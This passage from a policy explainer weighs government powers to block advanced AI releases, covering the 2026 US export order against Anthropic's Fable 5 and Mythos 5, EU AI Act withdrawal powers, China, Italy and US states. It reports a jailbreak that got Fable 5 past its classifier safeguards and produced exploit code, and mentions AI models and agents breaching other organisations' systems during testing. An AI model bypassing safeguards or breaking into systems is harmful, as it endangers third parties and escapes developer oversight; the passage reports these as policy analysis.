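# Should Governments Be Allowed to Refuse Deployment of Advanced AI on Safety Grounds?

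## What does it mean to refuse deployment, and why does the word "safety" matter?

A government refuses deployment when it stops or delays the release of an artificial intelligence model. In the simplest case, a company is ready to offer a finished model to customers, and an official forbids the release on the grounds that the model is dangerous but will not say publicly what the danger is.

On 12 June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department did something close to refusing deployment when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic complied but protested, while accepting in the same statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent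 and fair statutory process. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a legal power of that kind in an essay that Axios covered in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Much of the argument is therefore about who refuses, on what evidence, for how long, and how openly.

### Frontier models, deployment and internal use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. That definition is too vague for a statute, because a company cannot tell in advance whether "near the highest" includes its own product, so bills use something easier to measure. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. A developer also has heavier duties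 if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI, and the heaviest duties if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. None of this is law. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and pending in committee. The thresholds are also only a rough proxy for danger, since they measure what a developer put into a model, and a cheap model could be more harmful than an expensive one.

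Deployment means making a model available to users outside the company that built it. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for outsiders who receive a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company can send a model to independent testers without deploying it. Offering it to a dozen hand-picked customers does count as deployment. Companies sometimes choose to limit a release to selected customers, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company's own decision to limit access is not a government refusal, although the two may look the same to a customer who cannot get the model.

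Internal use, meaning a developer's or government's own use of a model that the public cannot access, has its own dangers. Scripps News recalled in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in 2026 some models breached other companies while their developers were still testing them. Refusing only deployment would not have prevented those breaches. By November, Amodei wanted risk-assessment rules to cover models in internal use too.

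### Five forms of refusal

A denied licence is the most orderly form of refusal. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it, so the authority can refuse simply by not answering. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed something close to this for AI in September 2025. According to Biometric Update, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a computing threshold to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, and they could deploy only if they complied. LegisLetter's page on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the penalty at a minimum of $1 million for each day of violation. In a licensing system the agency decides, and its refusal lasts until it changes its mind or the developer fixes the model, unless the statute sets a deadline. The public can read the rules but will hear of a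 particular denial only if the statute requires publication or the company complains, and a company with a rejected model may prefer to keep quiet.

An emergency order is a command to suspend or restrict one model because of an imminent danger. Two bills from July 2026 differ on who should issue it. The FRONTIER Act names the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act names the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final order after at most 90, but the Secretary could renew a final order repeatedly, with a new finding each time. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals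 and rescissions, with redactions where needed, but not provisional orders. Congressional committees would receive a provisional order within three days, but the public might never hear of one that lapsed with no further order.

A moratorium halts a whole class of activity, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A legislature usually makes the decision, and the rule has to be public because it binds a whole industry, but compliance is harder to see. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from TechTrenches, reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, apparently before a new model starts work on building its successor. That would restrict one internal use more than release. The post also criticises a delay that Anthropic had imposed on its own training, on the grounds that nobody outside the company saw the original start date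 or will see when training begins. Without inspectors, outsiders would have the same trouble checking a compulsory halt.

An export-control directive forbids giving foreign persons access to a technology without a licence. It can have the same effect as a ban, because a company that cannot sort its users by nationality has to shut off everyone, as Anthropic did in June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies the likely instrument as an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls. The letter imposes a licence requirement on a company at once, without the public comment that a new rule would normally need, and the restriction holds until the department lifts it. Since the letter goes only to that company, the public finds out only if the company or an official discloses it. In June, Anthropic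 published a statement and a U.S. official confirmed the letter, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The legal basis was still not public when Rozenshtein wrote three days later.

An informal request leaves the least public record, and it needs no named decision-maker or end date. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information). OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the release at the administration's request. Earlier that year, however, an anonymous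 official was the source for the news that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer an earlier Mythos model to roughly 70 more companies (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*).

Whether a government request amounts to a refusal depends on what happens to a company that says no. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the executive order of 2 June 2026, which invited developers to submit models for government review before release, expressly creates no licensing requirement. But the firm doubts that the review is voluntary in practice, given how suddenly export controls can follow. When companies wait for official approval that no law requires, the result is de facto licensing.

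### What the safety label changes

Officials can object to a product on many grounds, such as lost jobs, strain on a scarce resource, or offense to public morals. The White House gave both an economic and a security reason for objecting to the wider Mythos rollout: Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve so many customers, and the model was dangerous. Anthropic's spokesperson denied the first, telling Axios that compute "is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). On cyber capabilities, the spokesperson only thanked the administration for its partnership. One press statement is thin evidence, but it makes sense that a company would dispute the economic reason and not the security one, because it knows its own server capacity better than any official does but cannot know what an intelligence agency has learned about the people who might misuse its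 model.

That possible private knowledge explains much of why the word "safety" matters. Courts and legislatures tend to defer more when they cannot easily check a claim and a mistake could kill people. The FRONTIER Act would write such deference into law by barring courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final order had followed it. Decisions also come faster. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply in June, according to HSF Kramer, whereas an ordinary economic regulation would go through months of drafts and comments. Officials may also withhold their evidence. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and even the more formal procedure in the FRONTIER Act would allow redactions for national security and a classified annex for Congress.

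A government can have good reasons to refuse deployment quickly and to keep some of its evidence secret. Publishing a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would show people how to do it, and a year of rulemaking can't prevent an attack next week. But speed and secrecy are just as useful to an official with a weak case.

The label also makes critics of a refusal seem to be gambling with other people's lives, whereas critics of a refusal made for economic reasons are just taking a side in a policy dispute. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, made that charge in June when he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety, as Rozenshtein recounts. Industry replied mostly with a safety argument of its own, which is perhaps the only kind that carries weight once officials have mentioned a weapon. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote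 that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, the people who find and repair flaws in software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Companies meet the opposite suspicion when they raise the alarm themselves. Axios expected Amodei's proposals to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

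How much discretion the word "safety" gives a government depends on how tightly the law defines it. In the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and the definition does not cover lost jobs or public morals. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026) describes a much looser trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act, an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security. Those two grounds differ, because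 officials might want to keep a model from a rival's army even if it were harmless in the hands of every domestic customer.

### Three failures

A wrongful refusal blocks a model that the public should have had. This harms people who would have used it, but the harm is easy to overlook because nobody can point to the flaws a security team would have found with the model's help. A wrongful release happens when a dangerous model goes out because the government lacked the power to stop it or did not use that power. The victims may be easy to count, but the harm may be impossible to undo.

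The remaining failure is state monopoly, in which the government withholds a model from the public but keeps it for itself. This can happen even when officials are right about the danger. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting Mythos to selected organisations, and federal agencies wanted access too, as Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). A day later the administration was seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Within weeks the White House was opposing wider access for private companies. This was not a pure case, because Anthropic itself had kept Mythos from the general public, dozens of private organisations already had it, and agencies may have needed it to protect their own networks. But officials were seeking wider access for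 the state while opposing it for companies, which is consistent only if the state is a safer holder of the model than the companies it turned away. The FRONTIER Act comes close to assuming this, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

A rule that reduces one of these failures can easily increase another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that holding a model back for 45 days costs its users $100 million in lost benefits, and that releasing it now carries a probability *p* of a $1 billion disaster that the delay would prevent. Refusal is worth its cost when *p* × $1 billion exceeds $100 million, that is, when *p* is above 10 percent. Refusing at 1 percent will stop many models that would have done no harm, while waiting for 50 percent will let through some that do enormous harm. Moving the threshold only exchanges wrongful refusals for wrongful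 releases. Reducing both requires better evidence about *p*. Anthropic, which is not a neutral party, made the extreme version of this point in June, arguing that no developer can yet build a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards, so a rule that treats one narrow bypass as grounds for recall would stop nearly all new releases.

Getting better evidence also has drawbacks. The obvious way to get it is to let government experts test a model before release, and the executive order of 2 June contemplates reviews of up to 30 days, during which the state would have access to a model that the public lacks. Forbidding agencies to use the models they test would guard against state monopoly, but it would also deny them a tool for finding security flaws in their own systems before an attacker does. Publishing the reasons for a refusal helps outsiders catch a wrongful one, but it may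 also show attackers where to look. An automatic end date keeps a mistaken order from lasting forever, but it may allow a dangerous model to be released before the tests are finished. Even restricting only deployment, which looks like the mildest option, can produce an unplanned state monopoly, because the developer goes on using the model internally and agencies keep the access they obtained for testing, while the public has none.

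## Which governments can already block an AI model?

Several governments can already keep an AI model from the public, mostly under laws written for other purposes. Italy has used data-protection law, and the United States has used export law. China screens chatbots under rules about services that could sway public opinion. The European Union comes closest to having a power designed for this, because its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to withdraw a general-purpose model and fine the company if it does not.

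### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under *Article 93* of the Act, "where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) to meet routine duties, such as keeping technical documentation, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level.

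The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for risk reduction, but the clause on withdrawal, the harshest of these measures, does not require one if read literally. A court might well apply the requirement to withdrawal too, since it would be odd to recall a model for a danger that nobody had evaluated. The range of relevant dangers is also wide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier-AI rules, notes that American bills focus on mass deaths and billion-dollar damage, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

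Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. A rich enough company could in theory pay the fine and keep its model on sale, at least until the Commission opened another case.

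The Commission must also give the company its reasons. Article 94, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives model providers the protections of an older EU regulation on product safety checks. That regulation's article *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) requires the Commission to state the exact grounds for every measure, but not to publish them. It also gives the company at least ten working days to respond before a measure is taken, unless the matter is too urgent.

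In July 2026 the EU added another route for products built on AI models. Under *Article 75c* (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office can find that a company has broken the Act, order it to fix the breach within a set period, and charge it up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. This is an order rather than a request, but it requires a breach of the Act, and the AI Office must first send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The power covers products, such as chatbots, whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Commission was still consulting on the detailed procedure in October.

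The European Commission's powers over AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers and may use its formal powers if talks are not sufficient. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the Commission's summary of *Article 91*.

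The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. On 6 November the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the first steps are always requests for information but that investigations are possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

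The Commission does not appear to have restricted any model since August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, reports information-gathering but no restrictions. It also summarises an open letter to the European Council from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urging EU leaders to ensure that the Act is fully enforced, with steps ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

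One reason for the slow start may be a lack of evidence. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. The AI Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

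The Act also may not cover a model that escapes during testing, a doubt that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the lawyers are right, Article 93 is much better suited to withdrawing a model after release than to preventing its release. But developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so it should at least learn of a model early. The phrase "restrict the making available" could perhaps also cover a first release.

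### China

China's check comes earlier. Loesel (2026) gives the critics' account of it in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*. He writes that since 2023, every generative AI service open to the public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before deployment. Registration began as a light requirement, he says, but became licensing as regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its fit with "core socialist values". Loesel works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, and was arguing against a proposed White House review of new models, so his account needs checking against China's rules.

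In China, the main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other bodies issued in 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. This wording is loose enough to include most chatbots, though it does not cover every public service. The Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

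On paper, the filing looks like a formality. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which govern it, let a company file up to ten working days after launch. The regulator then has 30 working days to register a complete file, or to reject an incomplete one and give reasons. Those provisions do not cover refusing a complete file because of the answers a model gives. The Interim Measures deal with administrative licences in a separate article, which applies to services that need one under some other law. The security assessment does come before launch, but under 2018 rules the company carries it out itself, or hires someone to, and submits a report.

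The ideological criterion, by contrast, has been in the Measures from the start. Article 4 requires providers to uphold core socialist values and forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, in the same list as terrorism, pornography and false information. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee introduced a test of compliance. Under its Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, a developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Violations of core socialist values come first in the list of risks the questions must cover.

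Official practice seems to have turned filing into approval. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials were testing companies' models themselves. An employee of one AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. This is one anonymous account, but it fits Loesel's description and is hard to reconcile with a 30-day check for missing documents. The critics are therefore largely right that the filing rule has become de facto licensing, though less right to suggest that ideology became a factor later. Outsiders cannot tell how often the regulator refuses, because it publishes lists of the services it has registered (302 by the end of 2024) but not of those it has rejected.

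### Italy

Italy forced a leading chatbot offline before the Chinese measures or the AI Act existed. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover for companies that disobey. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so banning it from processing the data of people in Italy effectively bans the service there.

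The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued such an order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT produced false statements about individuals. OpenAI cut off Italian users. In April the Garante published a list of conditions, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to restore access on 28 April.

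The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025 it asked what data the company's chatbot collected and where it stored them. The two companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. But DeepSeek had already published its model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model, for anyone to download. People in Italy could still run their own copies without sending any data to China.

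The Garante did not ask in either case whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Its grounds for acting depended on privacy practices, regardless of how dangerous the model was. The ChatGPT order is still a useful precedent on procedure because it took effect immediately, and the Garante published its reasons with the order and the conditions for lifting it soon afterwards. Publishing these is easier for a privacy regulator, which has no attack methods to keep secret.

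### American export law

No American federal statute lets an agency approve or ban AI models as such, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department turned to export law. The Export Administration Regulations cover physical goods and "technology", which, Rozenshtein explains, means information necessary to develop or use other items the regulations cover. Under their deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the United States. If a model's weights were on the control list, a laboratory in San Francisco might need a licence before an Indian engineer on a work visa could open the files. The rule would not apply to a colleague with permanent residence, who would not count as a foreign person.

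The US Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement through a published rule or an "is informed" letter. The Biden administration used a rule to add model weights to the control list, but the Trump administration soon rescinded it. Until recently, letters had concerned hardware, such as Nvidia's chip exports to China, according to HSF Kramer. The controls on Anthropic's models, which Commerce imposed on 12 June and lifted on 30 June, were the first to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. The regulations require officials to explain a denied licence to the applicant, but officials don't have to explain an "is informed" letter publicly.

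The reach of this power depends on what the government claims to control. It most easily covers weights, since they are the technology itself. But when a company runs a model on its own servers, the weights stay there, so a control on them would not affect ordinary customers. It would block the company's foreign employees from the weights, possibly including the researchers who could fix the problem.

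The government could instead claim to control some of what a model produces. Working instructions for a cyberattack might count as information necessary for the use of a controlled item, in which case sending them abroad would be an export. But a company whose filters reliably block such answers would not be exporting controlled information, and the government would have no obvious reason to cut off customers who use the model for ordinary work.

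The broadest claim, that remote use is itself an export, is legally disputed. A person in Paris who sends a question to a server in Virginia receives an answer but not the model. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to American software that runs as an online service. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote use of controlled technology, and Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law may not go that far. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt. Commerce might avoid the dispute by arguing that a blanket cut-off is the only sure way to keep dangerous answers from going abroad. The case would then depend on whether the company's filters work, which is more a technical question than a legal one.

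Export law is also an awkward safety tool because it restricts access by nationality rather than by what people might do with a model. It cuts off a Canadian hospital but not a criminal with an American passport. This hardly mattered in June, because Anthropic had to shut off everyone. The company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. A future directive could therefore cut off only foreigners, which would serve national advantage better than public safety.

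### The American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate frontier models, but none lets the state block a release because officials judge the model dangerous. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315 had passed the Illinois legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three.

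The California, New York and Illinois measures all rely on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California shortens its limit to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Illinois would also require independent audits. The requirement closest to an approval process is that developers publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model, but they write the report themselves and no official has to approve it.

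SB 53 could hold back a release indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A company would break the law if it promised to withhold any model above a certain level of risk and then released one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue at which a developer counts as large. The RAISE Act and SB 315 allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Penalties this small are unlikely to change a decision about a flagship model, and a company can avoid them by promising less.

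Stronger state proposals have failed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition and replaced most of the text with provisions close to California's. Even the original prohibition would not have created a licence, since developers would have judged the risk themselves and the attorney general would have had to sue to challenge them. The remaining state rules may not last either, because the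 Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would bar states from specifically regulating model development for three years.

### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Measures | Duty to give reasons | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Request to restrict, withdraw or recall; fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Exact grounds, to the company | Information requests only, as of late November 2026 |
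| EU, Article 75c | Breach of the AI Act by a covered product | AI Office | Order to comply; daily penalties of up to 5% | Preliminary findings, to the company | None known |
| China | Public service able to influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration | Withholding registration; suspending a service | Reasons for rejecting incomplete files | Public lists of registrations, none of rejections |
| Italy | Unlawful processing of personal data | Garante | Ban on processing data of people in Italy; fines | Reasoned order, which the Garante published in both cases | ChatGPT (2023), DeepSeek (2025) |
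| US export law | Foreign access to controlled technology | Commerce Department | Licence requirement, at once if by letter | None to the public for a letter | Anthropic (June 2026) |
| California, New York, Illinois | Missing or broken safety disclosures | Attorney general, through the courts | Penalties of up to $1 million or $3 million; no safety veto | State must prove a violation | No power to refuse |

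## What happened when the United States restricted AI models in 2026?

Between late April and early July 2026, the Trump administration objected to one company's plan to share an AI model more widely, forced two newer models off the market, and held up the release of another. Congress had not written a law for any of these actions. The public record is patchy. Some of it comes from signed letters and company statements, but much comes from anonymous sources.

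### The objection to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed giving more organisations access. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) says Anthropic planned to expand access to 120 companies, whereas The Next Web says that adding about 70 would bring the total to 120. The Next Web's account is probably right, because the official who spoke to Bloomberg also put the expansion at roughly 70, according to The Edge Singapore.

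That official was anonymous, and no written objection appears to be public. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in". This confirms that officials had some say over who got the model, but not that they objected to the expansion. It is unclear whether Anthropic gave up the expansion or only slowed it. The company had reason to be accommodating, since it had only just begun to repair relations after a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its software.

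### The executive order of 2 June

Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House was ready to sign an order on advanced AI in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the delay to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory a testing programme should be. President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

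Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests, whether a model's cyber capabilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. That first release to partners could come well before the public launch, though news reports often shortened the arrangement to a review 30 days before release. Agencies had 60 days to design the details, so the framework did not yet exist when the administration intervened later in June.

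The order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement is narrower than both the administration and its critics have since claimed. It covers only what is "in this section", so it stops officials from using the review programme as a source of licensing power but does not stop them from requiring a licence under another law. A later section preserves agencies' existing authority, which for the Commerce Department included its powers under export law. The department's action against Anthropic ten days after the order was therefore consistent with the order's wording, though it fitted poorly with the order's references to voluntary collaboration.

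### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

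The administration did not publish the letter, but Reuters had obtained a copy by the following Monday and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review. The licence requirement was to last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach. Bloomberg's report, carried by the News Times (2026), says he gave no basis for the restrictions. But the Reuters report, carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both accounts can be accurate if Lutnick named a kind of danger without giving evidence for it, which would fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked specifics.

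In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). The decision to cut off access to the models thus seems to have received less formal scrutiny than the decision to restore it, which Lutnick attributed to two weeks of joint analysis.

Anthropic's shutdown also cut off allied governments, many of which were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. Washington made Anthropic cut off U.S. allies only a week after the president had instructed national security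 agencies to make sure that no company could cut off an AI system American forces depended on.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, often by rewording a request. Both sides treated a jailbreak as the cause of the order but disagreed about how serious it was.

David Sacks gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had tested Fable 5 and found a way around the guardrails separating it from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift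 them as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and that Anthropic had itself lobbied for regulators to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon. He denied that the controls were linked to the company's earlier quarrels with the administration.

Sacks gave this account under his own name, which makes it better evidence than an anonymous briefing. But by then he was co-chair of a presidential advisory council, and he said the account was what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. He may have been reporting what others told him about the crucial point, Amodei's refusal.

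Anthropic replied to the order the day it arrived. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that its own staff, the American and British governments and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

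On 30 June Anthropic gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found the technique, and in one case Fable 5 had found a flaw and also written code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic had not mentioned this code on 12 June. It had since given the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, also thought the technique was simple. According to Fortune (2026), she wrote that Amazon's researchers had used a manual process to turn Fable's output into scripts, which leaves some doubt about how much of the result the model produced itself.

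These tests are good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. They are weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because weak and strong models can both solve an easy problem. It matters more whether the technique would have worked on a hard problem that only a Mythos-class model could solve. The government believed that the technique gave Fable 5 Mythos-level capabilities, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic denies this. It screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous ones, and it had deliberately set them to block many probably harmless requests too. Anthropic says the technique got some of those probably harmless requests through, but not the dangerous ones.

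That explanation is plausible, but outsiders would need Amazon's report and access to the original safeguards to check it. The closest thing to an independent check is Anthropic's statement that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of the researchers' view, and strong safeguards can still have flaws. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's testers were much less alarmed than its Secretary had been.

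It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. The company mentions no request to do so in its statements of 12 and 30 June. It insisted that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to a recall, which is consistent with refusing to withdraw the model but isn't the same as refusing to repair it. Within 18 days it produced a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the classifier also stops more harmless coding requests. Perhaps Amodei thought in early June that the flaw was too small to justify blocking those requests, and officials heard this as a refusal.

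Other parts of the account come from unnamed sources. Semafor's sources said Amazon had alerted the government and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in touch with the administration. Anthropic later confirmed that the research was Amazon's, but an Amazon spokesperson would say only that governments often ask the company for security advice. Another Semafor source said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence shows that officials had such users in mind, but not that any had gained access.

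### How access came back

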